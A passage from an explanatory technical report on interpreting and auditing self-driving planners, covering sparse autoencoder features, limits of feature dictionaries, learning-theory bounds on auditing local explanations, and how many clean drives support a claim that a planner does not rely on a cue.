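| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |

The overall score was also higher than the original model's 0.524. The car made less progress but left the drivable area less often, which the researchers describe as more conservative driving.

This is good evidence that the three features matter to GTRS, but weaker evidence that anyone understands them. The paper does not say what they represent or report the effect of removing three random features. A feature that encourages risky trajectories on this benchmark might also help the car get out of an intersection in time. The paper also says that a complete dictionary with a clear meaning for every feature is generally not feasible.

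### A planner with one camera

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a simpler planner. It receives a front-camera image, four seconds of past motion and a route instruction (straight, left or right). It combines these into a list of 384 numbers, which four processing blocks update in turn. The planner then proposes 50 trajectories for the next five seconds and selects the one with the lowest predicted error.

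The researchers trained the planner on 250,000 samples from a Waymo dataset that emphasizes rare situations. They then trained one sparse autoencoder for each block on 415,663 frames. Each autoencoder had 384 features, at most 24 of which could be active at once. The activations also have 384 dimensions, so if the planner represents more features than that, some of them have to share an autoencoder feature.

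Linking features in the last block that tended to be active in the same frames produced four clusters: slow driving straight ahead, fast driving straight ahead, left turns and right turns. Assigning each frame to its most active cluster recovered the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy. The planner receives the route instruction as an input, which makes this result less impressive.

The researchers therefore measured how much each input affected the features. They ran the model on 9,000 images, pairing each image with every combination of three route instructions and two motion histories. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining 67% came from only the route instruction and the motion history.

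To find features that respond to what the camera sees, the researchers used an image editor to change traffic lights or add pedestrians and stop signs. This produced 615 edited images from 1,000 scenes. In one scene, turning a green light red strongly changed a small set of features, and the planned trajectory went from driving on to stopping. The editor sometimes made unintended changes, such as deleting parked cars while adding a stop sign.

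Gagvani and colleagues also increased features directly. Increasing feature 137 led to harder braking in all 64 scenes they tried. They then compared how the most responsive features reacted to stop-related edits with the effect of increasing those same features. But the signs matched in only 61% of cases, when about half would match if the two were unrelated, and the correlation was 0.172.

A feature's natural correlation with the car's behavior was no better a guide to its effect. For braking, the sign of the effect matched the sign of the correlation for only 56.7% of the features tested, and for path curvature the figure was 40.3%. Engineers who name a feature from the frames in which it is active therefore can't be sure what it does to the planner.

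The features did contain useful information. A small added network that used them to correct the planner's trajectory scores reduced the error of the selected trajectory by 3.44%, compared with 2.74% when the network used the original activations instead.

The researchers tested all of this on recorded frames, so the planner's outputs never affected later frames. They list this as a limitation, along with the single camera, the imperfect image edits and the moderate agreement between visual responses and steering effects.

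### Following features through an episode

A catalog of separate frames loses the order of events. Suppose the planner's pedestrian feature is active in the first four of eight consecutive frames and inactive in the last four, because the pedestrian has left the road. In eight frames from another drive, the feature is active in every other frame. It is active in half of the frames in both drives, but it switches once in the first drive and seven times in the second. The repeated switching may mean that the planner keeps losing track of the pedestrian.

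Ahmed and colleagues recorded such patterns for robot arms. For each named feature, they noted whether it was active, how often it had switched, and the share of recent frames in which it was active, measured over three lengths of time. A simple statistical model used these numbers to detect failing attempts. On two groups of simulated tasks, it scored 0.89 and 0.92 at ranking failed attempts above successful ones, where 0.5 is chance. With only the current activity of each feature, the scores fell to 0.81 and 0.79.

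The order in which features activate can also suggest what went wrong. In one robot's failed attempt to pick up a bowl, the feature for closing the gripper activated, but no feature for having grasped the bowl did. Similarly, a driving planner might activate a feature for speeding up while its pedestrian feature is still active. Such records give only a partial diagnosis. For one robot policy, a language model that read them identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases.

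The study also tested feature names more strictly than the two driving studies did. People usually name a feature after the inputs that activate it most strongly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post about features in a language model, warns that this gives false confidence in the name, because a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature was mostly active on text unrelated to the bridge.

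Ahmed and colleagues tested each feature's name on episodes they had not used to choose it. They kept the name only if the concept was true in at least 90% of the feature's activations above a set strength. These activations had to come from at least five episodes, with no more than half from any one episode.

Even a name that passes this test can mislead about the feature's effect. In one robot policy, a feature was reliably active during movement in a certain direction, but when researchers held it at a high value, the share of steps in that direction fell from 36% to 6%.

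### What the dictionary leaves out

A dictionary can include only features present in the recorded activations, and training favors the common ones. Suppose the reconstruction explains 99.5% of the variance over the planner's 200,000 frames. The missing 0.5% is as much variance as 1,000 average frames contribute, so the dictionary could fail completely on the 1,000 frames recorded in snow and still score 99.5%.

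*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports this problem with a rare concept. A dictionary trained on bird photographs had no feature for purple underparts because very few of the photographs showed them. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) suggests that the part of the reconstruction error that a linear formula can predict from the activation consists largely of features the dictionary has not yet learned.

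Training a separate dictionary for a narrower domain can help. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), dictionaries trained on clinical text left a smaller error on such text than general ones did, and that error had less linear structure. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialized dictionaries for rare concepts. Engineers could train a dictionary on night drives or snow, but only for conditions they have thought of and recorded.

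Analysts can lose rare features even after the dictionary has learned them. Before clustering, Gagvani and colleagues removed 125 of the 384 features because each was active in fewer than 0.5% of the validation frames, too few for reliable correlations. Of these, 44 were never active in validation, while the other 81 were active in some frames but do not appear in any cluster. The filter makes sense for describing ordinary driving, but a safety engineer should look at those 81 features first.

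*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that, without further assumptions, a method that only reconstructs activations cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together. Suppose every recorded pedestrian is on a marked crossing, and the pedestrian and paint features each have strength 1 along perpendicular directions. Two separate features add 1 + 1 = 2 to the sparsity term of the loss. One combined feature along the diagonal reconstructs the activation equally well but adds only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

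When pedestrians and crossings usually appear together in the data, training the dictionary will tend to produce a single feature for "pedestrian on a crossing". Switching it off removes both cues at once, so engineers cannot tell whether the planner uses the pedestrian or the crossing. The dictionary is least able to separate the two in the same data that would have taught the planner to rely on one in place of the other.

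Reconstruction also tends to be worse on new inputs. For two robot policies, Ahmed and colleagues compared the unexplained variance on the conditions used for training the dictionary with that on new starting positions or object layouts:

| Part of the policy | Training conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, one group of tasks | 19.5% | 22.3% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, vision and language part | 24.6% | 26.3% |
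| $\pi_{0.5}$, action part | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The increases are small, but the new conditions were still variations on familiar tasks, so the results do not show how well a dictionary trained on dry roads would reconstruct activations from icy ones.

### Different training runs, different dictionaries

Training a sparse autoencoder from different random weights can produce a different dictionary of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on the same layer of a language model, and only 30% of the features were shared between runs. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break down activations but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

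The disagreement may matter less for common features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that features which reappear across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features each have little effect, and most respond to rare, superficial patterns. As a group they still reflect real structure, but each run splits that structure into different features.

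That is somewhat reassuring for a claim about average behavior, but much less so for a claim about rare hazards, because a feature active in one frame in 10,000 has little effect on any average.

Ahmed and colleagues found better agreement for one of their robot policies, where two runs shared 81% to 83% of the named features. Those features had already passed the naming test, so they were probably among the more stable ones. Neither driving study reports comparing dictionaries trained from different random starts. Engineers who use a dictionary in a safety argument should train several this way and check whether the features they rely on reappear.

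A feature can also be specific to a few recordings. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* that most features in their robot policies matched memorized training sequences, while a few were general. They report that training a policy further on a small dataset increases memorization, and that larger datasets promote general features.

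Ahmed and colleagues argue that the method of analysis also matters. Swann and colleagues averaged each frame's activations before training the dictionary. By analyzing each activation separately, Ahmed and colleagues found many features whose names still described them accurately in new episodes.

### From a shared vocabulary to the domain

A dictionary makes some claims about the recorded drives easier to support. If the example planner has a feature for crossing paint, engineers can switch it off in every frame with a pedestrian at a marked crossing and count how often the planner no longer slows. This is much faster than editing thousands of images. The engineers should compare the result with the planner running on the unaltered reconstruction, because inserting the dictionary can itself change how the model drives.

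The count measures reliance on the feature, which may respond to more than paint. Engineers still need to edit some images to check that removing only the paint turns the feature off. If it does, the count estimates how often the planner relies on paint in the recorded frames. Whether that estimate extends to real driving depends on how they sampled the drives. So does any estimate of the share of the planner's behavior that the drives have not yet revealed.

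The dictionary cannot rule out that a planner relies on paint in conditions the drives didn't include. Planner A never relies on paint, and planner B relies on it only in low sun on wet asphalt. If the drives never included those conditions, the two planners can have the same dictionary.

An engineer might notice the difference when planner B encounters low sun on wet asphalt. If its activation then contains a direction that the dictionary lacks, the reconstruction error will rise, and the vehicle could record the frame for inspection. But a low error would not prove that the planner is working as before, because it could represent the scene with familiar features and combine them differently in a later layer, which the dictionary does not cover.

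## What learning theory says about explanations of unseen inputs

A feature catalog or a set of heatmaps describes recorded frames, and engineers want to know whether the description also holds for new ones. Learning theory is the mathematical study of how well conclusions from a sample carry over to new data, and it usually deals with predictions. For example, a classifier that is wrong on 2% of a large random sample will probably be wrong on about 2% of new inputs from the same source. Three papers apply the same kind of reasoning to explanations.

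An explanation that concerns only one frame can't be right or wrong about any other. Each paper therefore treats a local explanation as a claim about a group of similar inputs. The evidence for the claim depends on how many recorded frames fall into the group.

### Explanations fitted to recorded frames

Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, study explanations that approximate a complex model with a simple formula. Suppose the example planner chooses 6 meters per second when a pedestrian is 30 meters away, and an explainer's formula for its behavior near this frame reduces the speed by 0.2 meters per second for every meter closer the pedestrian is. At 20 meters, the formula gives 4 meters per second. If the planner actually chooses 3, the squared error is 1.

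The usual measure of such errors, neighborhood fidelity, takes a real frame, alters it at random and tests the frame's explanation on the altered version. The altered frames may look like nothing a camera would record, and a network's outputs on them can be erratic. Li and colleagues propose mirrored neighborhood fidelity (MNF), which swaps the roles. It takes a real frame $x$ as the target, picks a source $x'$ near it, and tests the source's explanation $g_{x'}$ on the real frame:

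$$\text{MNF}(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\big[(f(x) - g_{x'}(x))^2\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $D$ is the distribution of real frames and $N_x$ is the distribution of sources around $x$. Despite the name, a lower value is better.

Suppose an explainer fits its formulas to a sample $S$ of $m$ frames. With high probability, the error on new frames is limited as follows:

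$$\text{MNF on new frames} \le \text{MNF on the sample} + O\big(\rho_S \,\mathcal{R}_S \ln m\big)$$

The term $\mathcal{R}_S$ is the Rademacher complexity of the simple formulas, which measures how well they could fit pure noise. It typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. The other factor, $\rho_S$, is the disjointedness factor, which measures how little the neighborhoods overlap:

$$\rho_S = \int \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m p_i(x')^2}\;dx'$$

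where $p_i$ is the density of sources around frame $i$. If every frame has the same neighborhood, the factor is 1. If the frames fall into $K$ equal groups, each with its own separate neighborhood, every group contributes $\sqrt{1/K}$ and the factor is $\sqrt{K}$. It reaches its maximum, $\sqrt{m}$, when no two neighborhoods overlap.

The proof treats the whole set of explanations as one function with a random part, the choice of source. An explainer with $K$ separate neighborhoods can use a different formula in each, so it has more freedom to fit chance patterns in the sample. The disjointedness factor measures this freedom without counting the formulas, since there may be infinitely many.

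For 200,000 frames, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the added term has these sizes:

| Share of the distribution in each neighborhood | Frames per neighborhood | $\rho_S$ | Added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 200,000 | 1 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 100 | 2,000 | 10 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 100 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 1 | 447 | 1 |

The added term equals one over the square root of the number of frames per neighborhood, so narrow explanations generalize poorly. A formula fitted to a few frames can match them by accident. Widening the neighborhoods reduces this risk but increases the error on the sample, because no simple formula describes the planner in all traffic.

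Li and colleagues tested the trade-off on several public datasets of numerical tables. At suitable neighborhood widths, the disjointedness factor grew roughly as $m^{0.2}$, well below the worst case of $m^{0.5}$, without a sharp rise in error. In most cases, wider neighborhoods also narrowed the gap between error on the fitted data and error on new data.

The result is much weaker for camera frames. The paper acknowledges that practical neighborhoods in image data may hardly overlap, which would make the bound trivial. The bound also requires independent frames, but consecutive frames from a drive are not independent. Engineers must also choose the model and the neighborhoods before they use those frames to fit explanations. A good bound would still cover only the average error, which can be small even when a few explanations are badly wrong.

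The theorem is meant for explainers that learn from a shared set of recorded data. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which produced many of the heatmaps in earlier sections, computes each heatmap from the network and fits nothing to other frames. To extend these heatmaps to new frames, engineers first have to state what each one implies about those frames.

### Explanations that recur and explanations that do not

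Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, test explanations by looking for inputs that share them. They define two properties:

- Consistency: inputs that receive the same explanation should have the same output.
- Sufficiency: if an explanation also applies to another input, that input should have the same output, even if the explainer gave it a different explanation.

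Suppose 10 frames receive the explanation "pedestrian ahead", and the planner slows in 9 of them. Consistency is 0.9 for each of those 9 frames and 0.1 for the other one, so the average is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Another 10 frames also show a pedestrian ahead but received a different explanation, such as a red light. If the planner slows in 6 of these, it slows in 15 of the 20 frames to which "pedestrian ahead" applies. Sufficiency is therefore 0.75 for each frame that received this explanation and in which the planner slowed.

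To estimate consistency from a sample, Dasgupta and colleagues compare each frame with the others that have the same explanation and record how many of them share its output. A frame whose explanation appears nowhere else counts as zero. For $n$ independent frames, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most

$$\frac{4}{n} + \Big(\sum_\pi p(\pi)\,e^{-(n-1)q(\pi)}\Big)^2$$

where $p(\pi)$ is the share of inputs that receive explanation $\pi$ and $q(\pi)$ is the share to which it applies. For consistency, the two are equal. The sum in parentheses limits the bias caused by explanations that appear only once or not at all.

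With $K$ equally common explanations, this sum is $e^{-(n-1)/K}$. For 200,000 frames, it is practically zero with 10,000 explanations, 0.37 with 200,000 and 0.90 with 2 million. The sample therefore has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of distinct explanations. In an experiment with decision trees, whose explanations were exact by design, the largest tree had 2,048 possible explanations. The estimate took 4,300 samples to reach 0.9, when the true value was 1.

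If every explanation in a sample is unique, the sample cannot show how consistent the explainer is, however large it is. Suppose one explainer gives each frame its own explanation, while another pairs frames with opposite outputs and gives each pair its own explanation. The first has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.5. If there are infinitely many possible frames and none is likely to recur, a finite sample will almost surely not contain both members of any pair, so the two explainers will look identical. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that such cases exist for both consistency and sufficiency.

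Raw heatmaps are in this position, because two frames from different drives almost never have identical heatmaps. Rounding or grouping explanations makes them recur. On a table of census records, the estimated consistency of SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, rose from 0.02 with exact scores to 0.89 when the researchers kept only the signs of five top features. On a chess dataset, the same simplification raised it only from 0 to 0.35.

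For a planner, named features or clusters of heatmaps could define the groups. But 30 on/off features already allow more than a billion combinations, so engineers would have to keep the vocabulary small. A successful check would then support only the short description, such as "pedestrian and paint active", not the detailed heatmap behind it.

High consistency is also a weak form of faithfulness. SHAP scores sum to the output minus a constant, so inputs with identical scores have the same output, and the true consistency is 1. A heatmap that gives every pixel an equal share of the output is uninformative, but its true consistency is also 1.

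Consistency and sufficiency also depend on the mix of inputs. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the census records into two populations, Anchors was the most consistent explanation method in one and SHAP in the other. Engineers who extend a planner's domain to a new city would need to recheck its explanations there.

### The data needed to audit explanations

In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) define a local explanation of classifier $f$ at input $x$ as a pair $(R_x, g_x)$, where $R_x$ is the region around $x$ in which the explanation applies and $g_x$ is a simple classifier that should match $f$ there. Anchors fits this definition directly because its explanation is a box-shaped region in which the output should stay mostly the same. The paper interprets gradient heatmaps as linear classifiers that hold in a small ball around the input.

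The local loss is the share of inputs in the region for which the explanation gives the wrong output:

$$L(E,f,x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\big[g_x(x') \ne f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\big]$$

where $E$ is the explainer and $\mu$ is the distribution of inputs. An auditor chooses a threshold $\gamma$, such as 10%, and wants to estimate the share of explanations with a loss at or above it. This share is called the explainability loss. If an explanation states that the planner slows at wet crossings with a pedestrian, and it actually slows in 94% of such frames, the local loss is 6% and the explanation is acceptable.

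Locality, $\lambda$, is the probability that a random input falls in the smallest region used by any explanation. The auditor receives $n$ independent inputs with the model's outputs and explanations, and has no other access to the model. To measure the loss in a region, the auditor needs several of those inputs to fall in it.

The paper's auditing method divides the inputs into two sets. It takes the explanations from one set and tests each on the inputs from the other set that fall in its region. Apart from logarithmic factors, the method needs at most this many inputs:

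$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2}$$

$\epsilon_1$ is the relative error allowed in the threshold, and $\epsilon_2$ is the error allowed in the final share. To measure a local loss of 10% to within about 2 percentage points, an auditor needs roughly 900 frames in the region. If every region makes up at least 1% of the distribution, a sample of 200,000 frames will include about 2,000 or more from each, which is enough. A region that makes up only 1 in 10,000 frames will have about 20.

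The lower bound shows that no cleverer method can avoid this dependence in general. For any auditor, there are a classifier and an explainer with locality $\lambda$ for which the estimate is wrong with probability at least 1/3 whenever

$$n \le \frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1 - c_1\epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the larger tolerance and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. For small tolerances, the data needed therefore grows roughly as one over locality. The theorem requires tolerances below 1/48 and, roughly speaking, at least one feature that varies continuously.

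### Why more regions do not help

An auditor with one frame in each of a thousand regions cannot avoid the lower bound by combining the frames. The proof shows this by constructing two situations that produce the same data.

In a simplified version, the threshold is 8%. In situation A, half the explanations have a local loss of 0% and half have 20%, so half exceed the threshold. In situation B, every explanation has a loss of 10%, so all exceed it. If the auditor sees one frame per region, 10% of the frames contradict their explanation in both situations, no matter how many regions the auditor examines.

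A second frame in each region would help, because both frames contradict the explanation in 2% of regions in situation A and in 1% in situation B. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore use longer lists of loss rates whose averages, average squares and averages of higher powers all match. With tolerances of 0.01, each list has 24 rates, and even 23 frames from the same region cannot be used to tell which list applies. But 12 of the 24 rates exceed the threshold in one list and 13 in the other, a difference too large for one estimate to be accurate in both situations.

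The appendix gives explicit constants. According to its main proof, an audit can fail if

$$n \le \frac{1}{2592\,\lambda^{1-8\epsilon}}$$

For 200,000 independent frames and tolerances of 0.01, this means $\lambda^{0.92} \le 1.93 \times 10^{-9}$, or a locality below about 3.4 in 10 billion.

The theorem and one lemma state the formula with a factor of $1/\epsilon$ that the main proof omits. The lemma's calculation works with the factor included, which raises the limit to about 5 in 100 million. The figure of 3 in 10 billion is the cautious one because failure is possible at that level under either version.

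Neither figure is the point where audits become practical. At a locality of 1 in a million, a region of that size would contain an average of 0.2 frames out of the 200,000, so the paper's auditing method would not work. The lower bound does not settle whether a better method would.

### Three spheres

How small the regions have to be depends on the shape of the data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg illustrate this with three concentric spheres of almost the same radius in $d$ dimensions. A third of the inputs lie on each sphere. The classifier outputs +1 on the inner and outer spheres and −1 on the middle one.

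Suppose an explainer describes this classifier with a linear rule inside a ball. For any input on the outer sphere, either the rule is wrong on at least 1/6 of the inputs in the ball, or the ball contains at most $3^{1-d}$ of all inputs.

This is because a ball that contains more than this share must include large curved pieces of neighboring spheres. Each point on the middle sphere has a partner just outside the sphere with the opposite output, and a linear rule is correct on both only if its flat boundary passes between them. A flat boundary can separate at most a third of the pairs in these pieces, because the spheres curve away from it. The rule is wrong on at least one point in each remaining pair.

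The limit is 1 in 81 for five dimensions, the fewest that the proof covers. For 21 dimensions it is about 3 in 10 billion, and a camera frame has far more than 21 pixels. These limits do not apply directly to camera frames, however, because the researchers designed the spheres to be difficult and real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that image explanations are extremely local in practice, because the linear rule implied by a gradient heatmap fits one image so closely that it would hardly work on any other natural image. They base this on published heatmaps and do not measure locality. Engineers could estimate locality for a planner by stating the region each explanation covers and counting the recorded frames inside it.

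### How far the audit result reaches driving

The lower bound is a worst case, so a particular planner and explainer may be easier to audit. The bound matters most to a regulator or customer who receives recorded outputs and heatmaps from a manufacturer but can't run the planner. Such an outsider may be unable to tell accurate explanations from invented ones.

The restriction to binary classifiers does little to limit the result's relevance to driving models. "Slows" and "does not slow" are already two classes, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg note that their lower bound carries over to models with more classes or continuous outputs.

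Shapley values fall outside the theorem because they come with neither a region nor a local classifier. Relevance propagation does not state a region either. But if a method is exempt from the audit because it makes no claim about other inputs, that exemption is not evidence for such a claim.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) calls an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could be. By this definition, SHAP and Anchors are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, and gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if it could be any differentiable function. Stronger assumptions about the model can make explanations informative, but engineers would have to justify those assumptions for their planner.

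Shapley values averaged over a dataset can also depend on how a planner responds to scenes that never occur, even though engineers read the average as a summary of real driving. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) points out that a common version of Shapley values is computed partly from inputs outside the data distribution. For example, the computation may combine the sky from a night frame with the road from a midday frame.

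### What model access changes

A planner's developer is in a much better position than the outside auditor because its engineers can edit a frame, rerun the planner and record its internal activations. They can produce thousands of variations of a single frame, so they have enough data about those variations even when the region is small.

Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, study an auditor who can choose the inputs. The auditor wants to know whether a model is sensitive to a feature, and compares pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. This is the editing test for crossing paint in a more general form. If more than a share $\epsilon$ of all pairs produce different outputs, random testing finds one with probability at least $1-\delta$ after about

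$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

pairs. For a share of 1 in 1,000 and a probability of 95%, that is about 3,000 pairs. The number does not depend on the type of model, its number of inputs or the locality of any explanation. If the true share is below $\epsilon$ but not zero, there is no guarantee that the auditor will notice.

Explanations can reduce the number of queries when the auditor knows that the model has a simple form. For a linear classifier, a single counterfactual shows which features the model uses. The shortest path from an input to the opposite output runs in the direction of the model's weights, so the features that change along it are those with nonzero weights. Anchors saved many queries in the paper's experiments, but in the worst case they may be no more useful than the outputs alone. Neither saving can be assumed for a deep network.

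Engineers who want to know how often the planner relies on paint may therefore do better to edit random frames than to audit explanations.

Even unlimited queries to a driving model don't show its developer how often each input occurs on the road. Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Conditional Averages*, study how to estimate a model's average output in the neighborhood of each input, and apply their results to auditing explanations like those of Anchors. They prove that this estimation can be hard even when the learner knows the model completely, because the averages also depend on how common each input is.

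Suppose engineers know for certain that the planner slows for pedestrians on wet crossings in light rain but not in heavy rain. The explanation "slows on wet crossings" is then right in 99% of frames with pedestrians on wet crossings if heavy rain accounts for 1% of those frames, but in only 70% if it accounts for 30%. The engineers need weather data to learn which figure applies, because running the planner more often won't show how common heavy rain is.

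In Bressan and colleagues' analysis, the sample size needed for a known model grows roughly with the number of separate neighborhoods in which the model's output varies. One such neighborhood is manageable, but a domain with thousands of them requires data from each. Simulated frames don't solve this unless the simulator produces them with the same frequencies as real driving.

Rare, narrow conditions are difficult even for an auditor who can query any situation. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (2026) considers $M$ candidate policies (rules for choosing actions), of which at most $b$ stand out from a common background response in any one situation. To succeed with probability at least $1-\delta$, an auditor needs

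$$n \ge \frac{(1-\delta)M - 1}{b}$$

queries. Suppose there are 10,000 possible planners, each of which relies on paint in a different condition and behaves normally everywhere else. Identifying the actual one with 95% probability then takes at least 9,499 queries. The bound covers auditors who see only the policy's responses. Engineers can also look inside the network, and a feature for crossing paint might show them which conditions to test first.

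### Explaining the whole model directly

Engineers could also try to explain the whole planner instead of combining explanations of single frames. Whether this is easier depends on what they want to minimize.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) shows that, for a fixed number of input dimensions, the length of a local explanation grows only logarithmically as the model becomes more changeable or the permitted error gets smaller. The length of a global explanation can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. If each input is divided into 10 ranges and the explanation needs an entry for every combination, 3 inputs require 1,000 entries and 10 inputs require 10 billion. According to the paper, the limits should be tighter when the data vary in fewer ways than there are inputs, as road scenes do.

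*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) instead measures the computation needed to find an explanation, and shows that some global explanations are easier to find than local ones. It studies sufficient reasons, which are sets of input features that fix the output whatever values the other features take. A local sufficient reason has to work for one input, and a global one for every input. For neural networks, finding the smallest local reason is harder than finding the smallest global one. The global search takes only about one check per feature, and an engineer could run these checks with a neural network verification tool.

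A global sufficient reason is stronger evidence than any sample of explained frames. Suppose a time stamp always occupies the same corner of the image. If a verification tool proved that the remaining pixels fix the planner's output for every possible input, the proof would establish the absence claim that the planner never relies on the time stamp, even in conditions that nobody has driven.

Such a proof is difficult to obtain for a planner. Even a single check is coNP-complete for neural networks, so no known method is fast in every case, and checks can become impractical for large networks. A failed check would also be hard to interpret, because the tool might have found a pattern of pixels that no camera would record. Crossing paint has no fixed position in the image, so engineers could not state the claim as a list of pixels to ignore. They would first need a mathematical description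 of every way paint can appear on a road.

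## How many drives a claim of absence needs

Clean drives cannot prove that a planner never relies on crossing paint, but enough of them will rule out a rate of reliance above a stated limit. The number of drives needed depends largely on how many of the recorded frames are independent observations.

### The rule of three

Suppose the planner relies on paint in a share $p$ of frames, and engineers examine $n$ frames that they drew independently at random. Each frame is clean with probability $1-p$, so the chance of seeing at least one case of reliance is

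$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the planner relies on paint in 1 frame in 1,000, this chance is 63% with 1,000 frames and 95% with 3,000.

Now suppose the engineers find no case and want to know which rates they can rule out. At 95% confidence, they reject every rate that would have produced a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, so

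$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a random sample of $n$ drives contains no confirmed cases, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such cases is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If the sample contains one confirmed case, the 95% limit rises to about $4.7/n$. If the engineers retrain the planner because of that case, they have to start counting again.

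The 95% is how often the method gives a correct limit. It is not the probability that this planner's rate is below the limit, which also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe beforehand.

For 200,000 independent frames, the limit is 3/200,000, or 0.0015%. That is far too low for the example campaign, because its frames come from only 200 drives.

### Frames from the same drive

Give each frame the value 1 if the planner relies on paint and 0 if it does not. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of these values, and let $r$ be the correlation between two frames of the same drive. The sum over a drive of $m$ frames then has the variance

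$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)r\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)r]$$

If the frames were independent, only the first term, $m\sigma^2$, would remain. The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of frames by it gives the number of independent frames that would be equally informative about the average.

With 1,000 frames per drive and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the design effect is $1 + 999 \times 0.3 = 300.7$. The 200,000 frames count as about 665, and the limit rises from 0.0015% to about 0.45%. The last column shows how many clean drives the engineers would need to support the claim that the planner relies on paint in at most 1 frame in 1,000:

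| Correlation within a drive | Frames count as | Limit from 200 clean drives | Drives needed for 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200,000 | 0.0015% | 3 |
| 0.01 | 18,198 | 0.016% | 33 |
| 0.1 | 1,982 | 0.15% | 303 |
| 0.3 | 665 | 0.45% | 902 |
| 1 | 200 | 1.5% | 3,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the limit 11 times as high. Engineers cannot estimate the correlation from a clean sample, because every value is 0 and nothing varies. They could use the correlation measured for a cue that the planner is known to use, but the correlation for paint may be different.

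Combining the two formulas is also an approximation. The design effect describes the variance of an average, whereas the rule of three depends on the chance of seeing no case at all, which can vary even when the correlation is the same. Suppose reliance occurs in 1.5% of drives and takes up 30% of the frames in each of those drives. The correlation is then about 0.3, the overall rate is 0.45%, and a sample of 200 drives shows no reliance about 5% of the time, as the combined formula predicts. If the rate instead varies from drive to drive according to a beta distribution (a common model for varying rates) with the same correlation, the correct upper limit on the overall rate is only about 0.1%.

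Counting drives instead of frames avoids the problem. If frames from one drive are fully correlated, the campaign has 200 samples and the limit is 1.5%. For drives of equal length, this limit holds at any level of correlation, because the share of frames with reliance cannot exceed the share of drives that contain such frames.

The rule of three requires the drives to be independent. If the engineers drove ten routes 20 times each, and every drive on a route gave the same result, they would have only ten independent samples. The rule is inaccurate for such a small number, but solving $(1-p)^{10} = 0.05$ gives an upper limit of 26%.

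Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that driving data can cluster by route and weather, and they calculate how doubts about independence affect confidence in a safety claim. Their example claim is that a safety monitor, which allows or blocks a vehicle's planned actions, fails in at most 1% of its decisions. They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only partial prior beliefs and computes the lowest confidence in the claim compatible with them.

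Confidence grows with every correct decision if the assessor is certain that decisions are independent. With any doubt about independence, confidence grows at first but eventually falls toward zero, because a very long run without errors may mean only that conditions stayed easy, which is compatible with a poor monitor. This is a worst-case result, but it is a good reason not to extend a test campaign with more hours on the same empty highway.

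### Claims about one condition

All of these limits refer to frames or drives in general. For pedestrians at marked crossings, the example campaign has only 200 frames from ten encounters. If the frames of each encounter are nearly identical, the sample size for this question is ten:

| Independent encounters, all clean | Highest rate not ruled out at 95% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
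| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The same clean campaign therefore supports a limit of 0.45% for all frames, given the assumed correlation, but a much looser limit of 26% for encounters at crossings. Quoting the 0.45% figure in an argument about crossings would be badly misleading.

If a condition occurs in only one drive, we can claim almost nothing about how the planner behaves under it. Suppose only one drive included a crossing in low sun on wet asphalt, and the planner did not rely on paint in that drive. A planner that relies on paint in 95% of such drives would still have a 5% chance of producing this result, and recording the drive at a higher frame rate would not change that.

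### Shortcuts that the search misses

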